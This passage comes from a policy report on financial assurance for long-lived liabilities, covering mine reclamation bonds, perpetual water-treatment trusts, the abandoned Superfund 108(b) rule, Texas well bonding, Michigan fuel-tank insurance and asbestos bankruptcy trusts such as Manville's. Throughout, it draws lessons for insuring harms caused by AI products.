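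Travis Hackworth, a Republican state senator in Virginia, proposed a more modest fix to the pool. His bill would have tied the state's reclamation tax to coal prices, with regular reviews, and changed the fees that companies pay to join it. A Senate committee rejected the bill by nine votes to six on 10 February 2026, according to VPAP (2026), a website that tracks Virginia politics.

### Water that needs treatment for ever

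Polluted water from a mine may need treatment indefinitely, long after the pit has been filled. When mining exposes certain rocks to air and water, they produce acid, which dissolves heavy metals and carries them into streams. The reaction can go on for centuries, and somebody has to run a treatment plant for as long as it does.

The coal law handles long-term water pollution badly. It bars a regulator from approving a mine that it expects to cause such pollution, so an approved mine's first bond includes no money for treating it. When the pollution appears, often late in the mine's life, the regulator has to ask for more money from a company whose income is about to stop. Sureties are also poorly suited to covering long-term treatment, because they want a defined job and an end date for their obligation.

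A trust fund fits better, because it can pay out of its investment income. If treatment costs C dollars a year and the fund earns a real return of r, meaning its return after inflation, the fund needs

C ÷ r

to pay for ever. At $2 million a year, that is $100 million if the fund earns 2% and $50 million if it earns 4%. If treatment will not begin for twenty years, the fund can start smaller and grow.

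| Real return | Fund needed if treatment starts now | Fund needed today if treatment starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | $164 million |
| 2% | $100 million | $67 million |
| 3% | $67 million | $37 million |
| 4% | $50 million | $23 million |

The assumed return matters as much as the engineering. If trustees collect $50 million expecting to earn 4% but earn only 2%, the fund runs out after about 35 years, while the water still needs treatment. By then, the mining company and the officials who chose the 4% figure will probably be gone. A company negotiating its contribution has a strong incentive to favour an optimistic figure.

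Pennsylvania lets coal operators set up treatment trusts, which foundations maintain and the state monitors. The federal programme in Tennessee also allows them. West Virginia pays for treatment at abandoned sites from a fund that depends mainly on a coal tax. A 2022 actuarial report projected that the fund would lose half its balance within ten years.

The most expensive cases come from hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper and which the coal law does not cover. The federal government later considered a separate financial assurance rule for these mines under Superfund, its programme for toxic sites, but decided against it.

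In the mid-1980s, a subsidiary of the Canadian company Galactic Resources opened a large gold mine at Summitville, in Colorado's San Juan Mountains. It extracted the gold by trickling cyanide solution through heaps of crushed ore. The site leaked, and metals and acid badly damaged the Alamosa River downstream. In December 1992 the company went bankrupt and abandoned the site, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to take over immediately to keep contaminated water from overflowing.

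Colorado held less than $5 million in bonds. Published figures for the clean-up range from about $150 million to $250 million, depending on their date and what they include, so the bonds covered at most about 3% of the cost. Treatment continues and costs roughly $2 million a year. If the state had invested the full bond amount permanently at a real return of 2%, the income would have paid for about eighteen days of treatment each year.

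Pegasus Gold, which owned the Zortman and Landusky gold mines beside the Fort Belknap Indian Reservation in Montana, was better prepared. It had bonds of about $30 million for restoring the land and separate assurance for treating water. Pegasus went bankrupt in 1998, and the sureties paid. But the money for water was too little because treatment has to continue indefinitely, and from 2005 Montana's legislature put public money into a trust for later treatment. State and federal agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars beyond what the bonds provided, and they spend more every year that the treatment plants run.

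## Assurance rules for toxic sites, fuel tanks and oil wells

Financial assurance has worked better in some other polluting industries than in mining, where its record looks poor. For two of them, oil wells and fuel tanks, economists have measured how companies behaved before and after they had to buy cover.

### Boyd's review

Boyd examined how federal and state officials applied American assurance rules and how courts treated companies that tried to avoid them. He found many loopholes but concluded that, on the whole, the rules significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. He called his paper a "spirited defense" of the rules.

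This is an expert's judgement, unsupported by a statistical test. Boyd acknowledged that many of the rules were too recent to show whether the sums would be adequate over several decades, and that mining bonds, which had a longer record, had often been too small.

Boyd is more convincing on what assurance costs. Before new rules for oil tankers took effect in 1994, the shipping industry warned that insurers would withdraw and that trade might stop. One worst-case estimate of the cost was $450 million a year. The traditional insurers refused to take part, but new specialist firms replaced them, and shipowners paid about $70 million in 1996. Bonds for environmental duties cost roughly 1% to 1.5% of their face value a year in 1994. Boyd noted in an article for Resources for the Future, the research institute where he worked, that by 2001 the owner of a fuel tank could insure it for $400 a year,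 less than the cost of car insurance.

Pollution insurance had not always been so easy to get. Congressional auditors reported in 1994 that, of the waste companies they surveyed that had sought it between 1982 and 1991, 44% had been refused at least once. Boyd blamed much of this on laws that made companies liable for pollution that occurred before the laws were passed. Insurers feared that a policy on future leaks would leave them paying for old ones. He therefore favoured public money for old contamination, for a limited time, and private insurance for new contamination. Laws that made AI companies liable for models already in use could deter insurers in the same way.

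Many of the loopholes concern the size of the guarantee. Companies often estimated their own clean-up costs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the estimates for 89 of 100 landfills were too low, by $450 million in all. Fixed sums don't rely on company estimates, but they go out of date. Some wells from the 1940s and 1950s may still have had their original bonds in 2000. A company with many wells could also post one "blanket" bond for all of them, worth a small fraction of the total for separate bonds.

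Almost every programme let a strong company self-bond by passing a financial test. Dow Corning had an AA credit rating in 1994 and was bankrupt in 1995, largely because of lawsuits over its breast implants. It then told Michigan that it still passed the test for a hazardous waste site, arguing that the bankruptcy filing allowed it to leave the implant claims out of its accounts. Michigan rejected this argument. Injury claims over one product can therefore destroy a company's guarantee for an unrelated duty. Regulators may also learn of such trouble late, because under the hazardous waste rules a company that fails the test early in its financial year need not report it until 90 days after the year ends.

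Some guarantees that looked independent still depended on the company they covered. A large waste company's captive insurer held a significant part of its assets as an IOU from the parent company. Other companies went bankrupt with their trust funds only partly filled, and banks sometimes released trust money without the regulator's approval. Ekco Housewares submitted an insurance policy that it knew contained unacceptable exclusions, and backdated it to hide years without cover. A court fined it $4.6 million, and an appeals court slightly reduced the fine.

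The failure of a guarantor caused the most trouble. Frontier, an insurance company that sold many environmental bonds, lost its federal approval in 2000. Safety-Kleen, which ran about 30% of American waste management facilities, had bought about half its assurance from Frontier. Most of Frontier's customers found replacements, but Safety-Kleen went bankrupt that year and missed three deadlines to replace its bonds. The EPA could have closed the sites, but that would have cut off the income that might pay for their cleanup. West Virginia faced the same dilemma with its coal companies.

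Boyd thought regulators could correct most of these weaknesses, and the rules for ships and offshore platforms show how. Under those rules, claimants can sue the insurer directly, and it can't refuse to pay because the owner lied on the application or stopped paying premiums. The only defence it has beyond the owner's is that the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct. For platforms, the insurer remains liable for claims made up to six years after a spill. The fuel tank rules are much weaker on this point, since they accept claims-made policies and require the insurer to honour claims that arrive up to six months after a policy ends. Both periods are far too short for injuries that develop slowly.

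### The Superfund rule that never came

The 1980 Superfund law made polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites. Section 108(b) also directed the government to require financial assurance from industries that handle hazardous substances, in line with the "degree and duration of risk" they pose. The EPA was supposed to name the first industries within three years but did not do so until 2009, after environmental groups had sued and won a court order. It began with hardrock mining and soon added chemical manufacturing, petroleum and coal products, and electric power.

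After another lawsuit, the EPA published a proposed rule for hardrock mines in January 2017. It would have required mining companies to guarantee the cost of dealing with toxic releases, in addition to the reclamation bonds they already posted. The agency estimated that companies would have to guarantee about $7.1 billion in total, at an annual cost to the industry of $111 million to $171 million.

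In December 2017, under a new administration, the agency decided not to issue a rule. It argued that the worst sites dated from before modern regulation, that other state and federal programmes now covered the risk, and that taxpayers had seldom paid for mines operating under those programmes. It also estimated that the rule would have moved only about half a billion dollars of clean-up costs from the public to the industry over 34 years, or some $15 million a year. The mining industry and several western states made similar arguments and objected to a second layer of bonds.

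The programmes the agency pointed to included the federal rules for mines on public land. The Bureau of Land Management first proposed stronger bonding for these mines in 1991 and issued rules in 1997. According to Resources for the Future, a court threw out the rules in 1998 because the bureau had understated their effect on small firms, and a second version survived an industry challenge in 2001.

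The environmental groups replied that Congress had meant risk to people and the environment, whereas the EPA had considered mainly the financial risk to taxpayers. They also said that the existing programmes left gaps, because a reclamation bond may not cover a toxic release.

The cost comparison is the agency's best argument, although the agency put no value on accidents that the rule might have prevented. The argument from experience is weaker because a mine that opened under modern rules may not start to pollute until it closes. A short list of recent failures is therefore poor evidence about harm that takes decades to emerge.

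In July 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. The judges found the law ambiguous and the agency's interpretation reasonable, but they did not find that existing bonds were adequate. In December 2020 the EPA also declined to write rules for the other three industries. The Supreme Court has since said that courts should no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous laws, but it left earlier rulings in place. A future administration could still write a section 108(b) rule, but no industry is subject to one now, nearly 46 years after Congress ordered the rules.

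An AI law that directed an agency to set assurance requirements later, without stating an amount or a penalty for delay, could easily have the same result.

### Texas oil producers after 2001

Texas offers a good test of whether assurance changes conduct, as distinct from whether it raises enough money. A law passed in 2001 required oil and gas producers to obtain bonds or similar private cover against damage they might not be able to pay for. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, so the requirement took effect at different times for different producers.

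*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to follow producers before and after the change. Small producers reacted much more than large ones, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's short account of the paper, compares violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the law. Small producers' violations fell noticeably, while large producers' violations did not change meaningfully.

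Part of the improvement came from companies leaving. In an earlier version of the paper, Boomhower estimated that about 6% of producers left the industry almost at once, and the worst environmental offenders were prominent among them. The smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their oil production by about 5%. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. The rest was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

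The contrast between small and large producers makes other explanations less likely. A fall in the oil price or a new attitude among inspectors would probably have affected both groups. The pattern also suggests that Boyd was right about deterrence, at least in this industry.

The result has limits. Boomhower measured violations that inspectors recorded, and inspectors can miss some. He also couldn't observe damage that would emerge decades later. Sureties in the study could check a driller's record before deciding whether to trust the company, but a new AI company may have no record to check.

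### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

From the late 1980s, federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly filling stations, to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Private insurance was scarce, so many states set up public funds. An owner typically paid $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a tax of about one cent a gallon on motor fuel paid for the rest.

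By the mid-1990s the public tank funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan's fund needed another $234 million, but the legislature closed it to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared reported leaks in the two states and in Indiana, which also kept a public fund. Their records covered about 236,000 tanks over 14 years.

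| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal law required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But the rate fell more in Michigan, by 3.95 leaks per 100 facilities, than in Illinois, where it fell by 2.42. The difference of 1.53 is about 23% of Michigan's original rate, or roughly 400 fewer leaks a year and more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided spending about $400 million.

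Unlike the public funds, private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An earlier leak raised the price by 10% to 20%. A station that replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early would have saved about $3,300 in premiums. Spending the money a year sooner would have cost it about $2,700, on the economists' assumptions. An owner in Illinois would have borne the same cost but saved nothing in premiums.

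Owners' behaviour fits this explanation. At sites that stayed open, the number of tanks over 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois and did not rise in Michigan. About half of Michigan's additional improvement over Illinois came from these sites, and the rest came from Michigan owners closing the leakiest sites.

Some filling station owners had predicted that the federal rules would ruin them, and many sites did close. Between 1990 and 2003, the number of active sites fell by 61% in both Michigan and Illinois, even though Illinois continued to subsidise owners' cover. Private insurance therefore seems to have affected which sites closed more than how many.

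Yin and colleagues doubt that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down. An owner who concealed a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of cover. State inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's tanks each year, and a buyer would normally test the soil before buying a site. These are good reasons, but they had no direct count of unreported leaks.

A harder problem is that Michigan started with older tanks. Its long-running sites had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois. It had more leaks to eliminate as the 1998 deadline approached, so some of the 23% drop might have happened anyway. The generous public fund may also have encouraged owners to look for old leaks while it would still pay. Installation dates were missing for 53% of Illinois's tanks and 64% of Indiana's, and only one state made the switch. The direction of the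 effect is believable, but its size is less certain.

The study is also about preventing leaks and does not show that private insurance paid for all of them. After 1995, about 5.8 of every 100 active sites in Michigan reported a leak each year. If each leak cost $125,000 to clean up, the expected annual cost would be about $7,200 per site. Yet in 1997 three insurers quoted between $825 and $5,610 for typical three-tank sites. The comparison is rough because the clean-up figure is a later national average, but insurers could hardly have charged so little if they had expected to pay for every leak. Tank policies usually cover only leaks that began after a specified date, so owners or the public probably paid for much of the older contamination.

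*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) gives theoretical reasons why insurance might work better than the alternatives. Fines have little effect on judgment-proof firms, and firms ignore safety rules that regulators lack the resources to enforce. An insurer has a reason to check whether firms are operating safely because its own money is at stake.

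Once a government has offered cheap cover to thousands of small businesses, it is hard to withdraw. More than 30 states still had a public tank fund in 2011, although Boyd had written in 2001 that most states had closed theirs or were doing so. Eight of the funds were insolvent, with $2 billion in unpaid liabilities.

### Well bonds and the cost of plugging

An oil or gas well needs plugging when production ends, or it can leak into groundwater and the air. The bonds for this work have been far too small, although plugging a well, like filling in a mine, is a known duty that a bond should in principle suit well.

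GAO calculated that the Bureau of Land Management held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well in 2018, down from $2,207 in 2008. GAO used a low estimate of $20,000 and a high estimate of $145,000 for the cost of plugging a well and restoring the site. The average bond would have covered about 11% of the low estimate and 1.5% of the high one. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the bureau identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because operators' bonds were too small.

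The sums were low because nobody had updated them. The minimum for a single lease had been $10,000 since 1960, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to more than $100,000 by 2024. In June 2024 the bureau raised the minimum to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *New Mexico’s Federal Oil and Gas Boom Could Have Raised Billions More* (2026). The bureau can ask for more if an operator has broken the rules or if clean-up looks unusually expensive. The new minimums applied immediately to new leases, but the bureau gave holders of existing leases several years to comply.

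This was a large improvement, but the minimum amounts still don't rise with the number of wells. The Interior Department has put the average cost of dealing with a federal well at about $71,000. At that price, a company with 100 wells in a state would face a bill of $7.1 million, and the $500,000 minimum bond would cover 7% of it. A flat minimum also doesn't discourage the company from drilling or buying more wells.

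The Texas law that Boomhower studied improved companies' conduct, but the bonds fell far short of the cost of plugging abandoned wells. Fourteen years after the law, bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what the state spent on this work, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas. The state then had more than 6,000 orphan wells, meaning wells without a solvent owner. By May 2025 it had nearly 8,900, among more than 150,000 inactive wells, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Some had burst and spilled brine, costing the state millions of dollars. A new law makes companies responsible for plugging wells that have been inactive for 15 years, but the regulator does not have to enforce it until September 2027.

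These figures are consistent with Boomhower's. A small bond can keep out a reckless driller if the surety refuses to sell it one, and still pay for very little when a more careful driller fails. Anyone designing assurance for AI would need to decide whether they want to screen companies or compensate victims, because a modest bond might screen usefully but leave victims with almost nothing.

Old wells, like old coal mines, also tend to end up with weak companies. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) assembled records of hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Owners sold wells more often as the wells aged and earned less, and low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. After a sale, wells produced about as much as comparable wells but were less likely to be plugged. If a regulator sets a bond at the first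 owner's permit and never revises it, the bond cannot account for later transfers to weaker owners.

### Offshore platforms

The sums are larger for offshore oil and gas. In 2024 congressional auditors found about $3.5 billion of supplementary assurance, against estimated costs of $40 billion to $70 billion for removing wells and platforms. This gap overstates the risk to the public, because financially strong companies own much of the equipment. Earlier owners also remain liable for what they installed, so if a small company fails, the government can pursue the oil major that sold it the platform.

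The Interior Department tightened the offshore rules in April 2024. Companies would need no extra assurance if they had an investment-grade credit rating or oil and gas reserves worth at least three times their removal costs. The others, mostly smaller companies, would have to provide an estimated $6.9 billion more. A former owner's wealth would not exempt them. Producers and several Gulf states sued, arguing that the former owners' liability already protected taxpayers.

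They had a point, but Boyd had already listed the drawbacks of relying on business partners to pay. The partners may be insolvent too, and even solvent ones can spend years in court arguing over how much each owes. The credit-rating exemption also has a weakness, because a highly rated company can fail quickly. Dow Corning collapsed within a year of holding an AA rating.

In February 2025, under a new administration, the department ordered a review of the onshore and offshore rules. That May it said it would rewrite the offshore rule so that producers could spend the money on leases and drilling instead. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the higher onshore minimums were still in place in May 2026, although the transition for existing leases was incomplete. Companies that expect a rule to be weakened have little reason to buy cover early.

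### Why tanks and wells were easier to insure

Insurers could price coverage for fuel tanks because there were hundreds of thousands of similar tanks. An insurer with that many examples can learn how often a 30-year-old steel tank leaks and charge its owner accordingly. A leak at one station doesn't cause a leak at another, so claims arrive fairly steadily, unlike the failures of coal companies, which cluster in a slump.

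Leaks are also measurable. Since 1993 every American tank system has needed a way to detect them, and a soil test can settle most disputes about leaks. The damage has a known remedy, which is to remove the tank and dig out or pump away the contamination. In the early to mid-1990s this typically cost between $60,000 and $100,000. A leak that reached a town's water supply could cost far more, but most leaks cost well under the $1 million of coverage that the law required. Insurers could also tell owners how to reduce the risk, since a double-walled tank with a corrosion-proof coating rarely leaks.

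Oil wells share several of these advantages. Their depth and age give a reasonable idea of what plugging will cost, and inspectors can see whether a well has been plugged.

Despite these advantages, tank insurance was scarce in the 1980s. The market grew only after federal technical standards had made tanks safer and public funds had paid for many old leaks. If the government had simply required private insurance from the start, thousands of fuel stations might have closed, or more likely the government would have postponed the requirement.

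Among slow AI harms, security flaws in AI-written code most resemble leaking fuel tanks. They are numerous, other software can search for them, and a programmer can often estimate the cost of a repair. But thousands of customers may run the same faulty code, so one discovery could produce thousands of claims at once. Psychological injury from a companion chatbot resembles a leaking tank much less. A single chatbot may talk to millions of children, its developer can change it overnight, and no test can show how much it contributed to a user's depression at age thirty.

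## Asbestos insurance, bankruptcies and compensation trusts

After asbestos companies failed, lawyers and bankruptcy courts used whatever money, shares and old insurance remained to set up trusts, which now compensate people injured by the companies' products. These trusts are not financial assurance, because no one made the companies set money aside for those people beforehand. They show how people whose injuries appear late fare when no one has secured funds in advance. Asbestos is also a closer precedent for AI than mines or fuel tanks are, because the liability was uncertain from the start.

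### From exposure to the first verdicts

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and American builders, shipyards and carmakers used it heavily for most of the twentieth century. Breathing the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. According to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), doctors recognised asbestosis as early as 1900 and had established the link with mesothelioma by 1960, yet American consumption did not peak until 1973. Estimates of how many Americans were exposed range from 27 million to 100 million.

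Austern (2002), a lawyer for the largest asbestos trust, told the Senate that asbestos diseases appear 10 to 45 years after first exposure. People who filed claims in 2000 had typically first worked with asbestos around 1960, well before asbestos use peaked.

Workers sued Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, as early as the 1930s, but those cases were settled. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers for the first time, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. In the early cases, the workers' lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had known of the danger and concealed it, or could have foreseen it. By 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies, according to RAND's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), by Dixon, McGovern and Coombe. A coalition of asbestos defendants and insurers helped pay for the study, as did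 RAND's own civil justice institute.

### Which year's policy must pay?

Throughout these decades manufacturers had bought ordinary liability insurance, mostly occurrence policies, so the date of the harm decided which policy had to pay. That date is much harder to determine for a man who breathed asbestos from 1955 to 1965 and learned in 1985 that he had cancer than for someone hurt in a car crash. In the early 1980s federal appeals courts reached three different conclusions about how to date asbestos harm.

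| When the harm happened | Leading case | Policies that could answer for this man | Number of annual policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| While he breathed the fibres | *Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980) | 1955–1965 | 11 |
| When the disease became apparent | *Eagle-Picher* (1982) | 1985 | 1 |
| Throughout, from first exposure to diagnosis | *Keene* (1981) | 1955–1985 | 31 |

The *Keene* court let the company choose any one of the 31 policies to pay the man's whole claim. Thousands of workers were sick, and when their claims used up one policy, the company could turn to another year's. The broadest rule therefore gave victims access to far more money.

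It also made insurers pay for a disease they had not considered when they set their premiums. From about the mid-1980s, insurers excluded asbestos from new liability policies, as some now do with AI. If every court had dated the harm from diagnosis, these exclusions would have left people who fell ill later with no cover. The other two rules still required insurers to pay out on the old policies.

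But most of those policies capped the total the insurer would pay for product claims in any one year, and the main manufacturers exhausted one policy after another. Some insurers struggled too. Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly on old American asbestos and pollution policies, and in 1996 it moved its pre-1993 liabilities into a separate company.

Even so, the old policies have contributed a great deal. Austern cited two actuarial firms' estimates of the eventual cost of American asbestos claims. One put the total at $250 billion, with insurance covering $150 billion (60%), and the other at $275 billion, with insurance covering $100 billion (36%). Both assumed that every insurer would stay solvent. This insurance was the largest source of money arranged before the victims fell ill, although no American law had required manufacturers to buy it. In Britain,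 by contrast, many mesothelioma payments come from employers' insurance that was compulsory.

Collecting on such old policies takes good records. *Manufacturing Cos. Score $23M Win In Lengthy Asbestos Suit* (2025) describes a case in which the manufacturers Carrier and Elliott relied on an expert who had matched more than 830,000 payments to individual policies. An AI company that wanted its 2027 policy to pay in 2042 would have to keep similar records. An insurer mindful of past asbestos claims would also charge more for the policy or refuse to sell it.

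### How a bankruptcy trust works

By 2011 about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, according to GAO. Johns-Manville, which filed in 1982, was among the first. It was still solvent on paper, but it could not put a limit on what it would owe. Its lawyers and the court devised a trust to take over its asbestos liabilities, and in 1994 Congress wrote a revised version of the arrangement into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code. The process has five main steps:

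1. The company files for bankruptcy, which halts all lawsuits against it.
2. The court appoints a future claimants' representative, who speaks for people who have not yet fallen ill or not yet filed a claim.
3. The company negotiates a plan with its creditors, including lawyers for the people already suing. At least 75% of the current claimants must approve it, and their claims must make up two-thirds of the total value of those voting.
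4. The company transfers its asbestos liabilities to a trust, together with cash, shares, insurance rights or other assets. The trust must be entitled to a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a subsidiary.
5. The court bars all further asbestos suits against the company. Anyone who falls ill later can claim only from the trust.

The law also requires the trust to treat present and future claims in much the same way. This is difficult because the two groups compete for the same money and only current claimants vote on the plan. The future claimants' representative has no vote, but after the trust opens, the trustees generally need the representative's consent to change how much they pay.

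The 2004 case *Combustion Engineering* shows how a company can exploit the voting rule. Before filing for bankruptcy, the company paid many current claimants most of what it owed them but left each with a small unpaid "stub claim". These claimants could therefore vote on the plan, but had little reason to worry about how it would treat anyone else. An appeals court threw out the plan. RAND notes that a company that negotiates a plan before filing needs no court-appointed representative for future claimants until it files, when the main terms may already be settled.

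Section 524(g) applies only to asbestos. An AI company with thousands of injury claims could not use it, and its future claimants would have no statutory right to a representative.

### The payment percentage

A trust first puts a value on each claim, usually from a fixed schedule of diseases. Most trusts can't afford to pay that value in full, so they pay a share of it, called the payment percentage:

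payment percentage = assets ÷ present value of all expected claims

Present value means the amount needed today to pay those claims as they fall due, allowing for investment income. In practice the trustees also subtract running costs. A trust with $2.5 billion that expects claims worth $25 billion pays 10% of each claim, so a person with a $200,000 claim receives $20,000.

The trustees know their assets fairly well but can only forecast the claims. Suppose this trust pays 10% on the first $10 billion of claims, which costs it $1 billion. Ignoring investment income, it has $1.5 billion left and expects $15 billion more in claims. If a new forecast doubles that to $30 billion, the trust must cut its payments to 5%. With a correct forecast at the start, it could have paid everyone 6.25%. Early claimants keep the difference, so people who fall ill later receive less because of the mistake.

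### The Manville trust

The Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust opened in 1988 and expected to pay every claim in full. Estimates of its initial funding range from $2.05 billion to $2.5 billion. At one point the planners expected an average of about $25,000 per claim, and the bankruptcy plan forecast 83,000 to 100,000 claims. At that average, the claims would total $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion, roughly equal to the initial funding, so the plan had almost no margin for error.

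The trust received more than 100,000 claims within a year. In 1990 a court found that it could not pay everyone in full, and the trust stopped payments until 1995, except to people in extreme medical or financial need. *Asbestos Trust Pays Out $60.7 Million* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that the trust had paid victims nearly $1 billion by March 1991. If it had paid 10% of each claim's full value, the same money would have covered about ten times as many equivalent claims.

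The difficulty arose partly because not all of the trust's wealth was in cash. The trust came to own 80% of Manville's shares and relied on the company for dividends, according to a Manville speaker's talk preserved by JM Retirees (1993). Victims of the company's products therefore depended on its future profits.

The trust has changed its payments several times since then. Mesothelioma claims illustrate the effect.

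| Date | Payment percentage | Standard value of a mesothelioma claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100% | Assessed individually | Full value |
| 1990, with regular payments from 1995 | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| June 2001 | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| September 2002 | 5% | $350,000 | $17,500 |
| April 2013 | 7.5% | $350,000 | $26,250 |
| Late 2024 | 5.1% | $350,000 | $17,850 |

The April 2013 figure comes from a list of trust payments in the records of the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013). The percentage alone is a poor guide to payments, because in 2002 the trust raised the value of mesothelioma claims and tightened its rules for other diseases. A $20,000 payment in 1995 was worth roughly $41,000 in 2024 prices, so a mesothelioma victim now receives less than half as much as in 1995, after inflation. By late 2024 the trust had about $558 million left, and it expects claims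 until around the middle of the century.

### Thirty years of wrong forecasts

Lederer, who had been the trust's chief financial officer since 1991, told the Senate that its forecasting record was "decidedly mixed" (*Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, 2005). The figures below combine his account with Austern's count of claims received each year.

| Year of forecast | Claims the trust had already received | Future claims expected |
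|---|---|---|
| 1983 | None, as the trust did not exist | 45,000 by 2009 |
| 1986 | None | 83,000–100,000 |
| 1993 | 185,000 | 302,000 or 317,000, from two teams |
| 1995 | 224,000 | 511,000 |
| 1997 | 306,000 | 550,000 |
| 2001 | 449,000 | 1,422,000, within a range of 748,000 to 2,685,000 |
| 2005 | About 675,000 | 900,000, within a range of 600,000 to 1,500,000 |

By September 2009 the trust had received 817,264 claims, more than eight times the maximum in the bankruptcy plan.

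Alexander Walker, who made the 1983 forecast, warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if lawyers filed claims for large numbers of people whose X-rays showed only slight changes. The trust's planners had this warning but planned for far fewer claims. Lawyers did file such claims in large numbers, and by 2005 the trust had received about 573,000 claims for diseases other than cancer.

Lederer thought that cancer claims were easier to predict because the risk of cancer depends on how much asbestos a person breathed, while other claims depended more on lawyers, screening programmes and the trust's own rules. His figures support him only in part. Cancer claims exceeded the 1993 forecast by 77%, compared with 163% for other diseases. But cancer claims exceeded the 1997 forecast by 40%, compared with only 12% for other diseases. Over less than five years, the 2001 forecast was too high by 8%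 for cancer and 22% for other diseases.

Asbestos forecasters had decades of medical research on the cancers it causes. Nobody has a comparable way to predict illness at age thirty from hours spent with a companion chatbot, so an AI fund would start with less evidence for estimating claims than the Manville trust had in 1988.

### The other trusts

Most of the money arrived much later than Manville's. In 2000 there were 16 trusts with $4.2 billion. By 2011 there were 60, and companies had put in about $37 billion, according to GAO. By the end of 2010 the trusts had paid at least $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims, an average of about $5,300 per claim. But one person can claim from many trusts, and no public record shows the total any individual has received.

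RAND examined the 26 largest active trusts and found that the median trust paid 25% of a claim's assigned value, with a range from 1.1% to 100%. After the trusts applied these percentages, the median standard payment for mesothelioma was $27,000 and the highest was $240,000. Victims with the same disease could therefore receive very different amounts depending on which company's asbestos they had been exposed to.

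The trusts are cheap to run. In 2008 about 95% of their spending went to claimants, before the claimants paid their own lawyers. In ordinary asbestos litigation through 2002, the share was 69%. RAND's 95% figure excludes the legal costs of setting up the trusts.

Later evidence suggests that many trusts have been running down. Scarcella and Kelso, in *Dubious Distribution*, calculated that companies had contributed $40 billion between 2004 and 2016 and that $25 billion remained. Of 35 trusts operating in early 2008, 21 later paid, on average, only 60% of what they had paid that year. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents many companies that face asbestos suits, commissioned the study through its Institute for Legal Reform. The $25 billion is hard to interpret because a trust that must pay claims for decades ought to have a large balance.

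Payment percentages have risen as well as fallen. The trust for Celotex, a maker of building materials, raised its percentage from 6.5% to 7.7% in 2015 (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, *Payment Percentage Adjustment*, 2015). The percentage had reached 8% before the trust cut it to 7% in June 2023 (Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust, 2023). The APG Trust raised its percentage from 4.5% to 5.3% and promised extra payments to most people who had already settled at a lower rate (APG Trust, *Notice of Payment Percentage Increase*, 2023). Starting low is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because a trust can top up earlier payments but can't recover money it has overpaid.

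### Did bad claims drain the trusts?

Defendants, insurers and the Chamber of Commerce tend to attribute the low payments to weak checks on claims. The trusts' own figures suggest that a shortage of money from the beginning also contributed.

Manville's filings are good evidence that checking claims reduces the number filed. In the mid-1990s the trust began sending claimants' X-rays to independent readers, and it rejected or downgraded thousands of claims. New filings fell from 51,057 in 1996 to 23,674 in 1997. Claimants sued over the programme, and after a settlement in 1999 filings rose to 58,041 in 2000 and 89,438 in 2001. That second surge led directly to the cut to 5%. The trust adopted stricter medical rules in 2002, and by 2005 it was receiving American claims at a rate of fewer than 20,000 a year. Other events contributed, including a rush to file before the stricter rules took full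 effect in October 2003, but the pattern would be hard to explain if checks had no effect on filings.

The evidence of outright deception is weaker. *Insights & Inconsistencies*, a study by the lawyers James Stengel and Anne Malik, also for the Chamber, compared what 100 randomly chosen claimants had told different trusts, according to Claims Journal. Of these claimants, 69% had not listed every employer, 55% had given conflicting dates, and 21% had more serious problems, such as different diagnoses or implausible accounts of exposure. An elderly man may honestly misremember the dates of a job from forty years ago, and a shipyard worker could easily have breathed several companies' asbestos. The 21% is more troubling, but the study did not establish how many of these claims were false.

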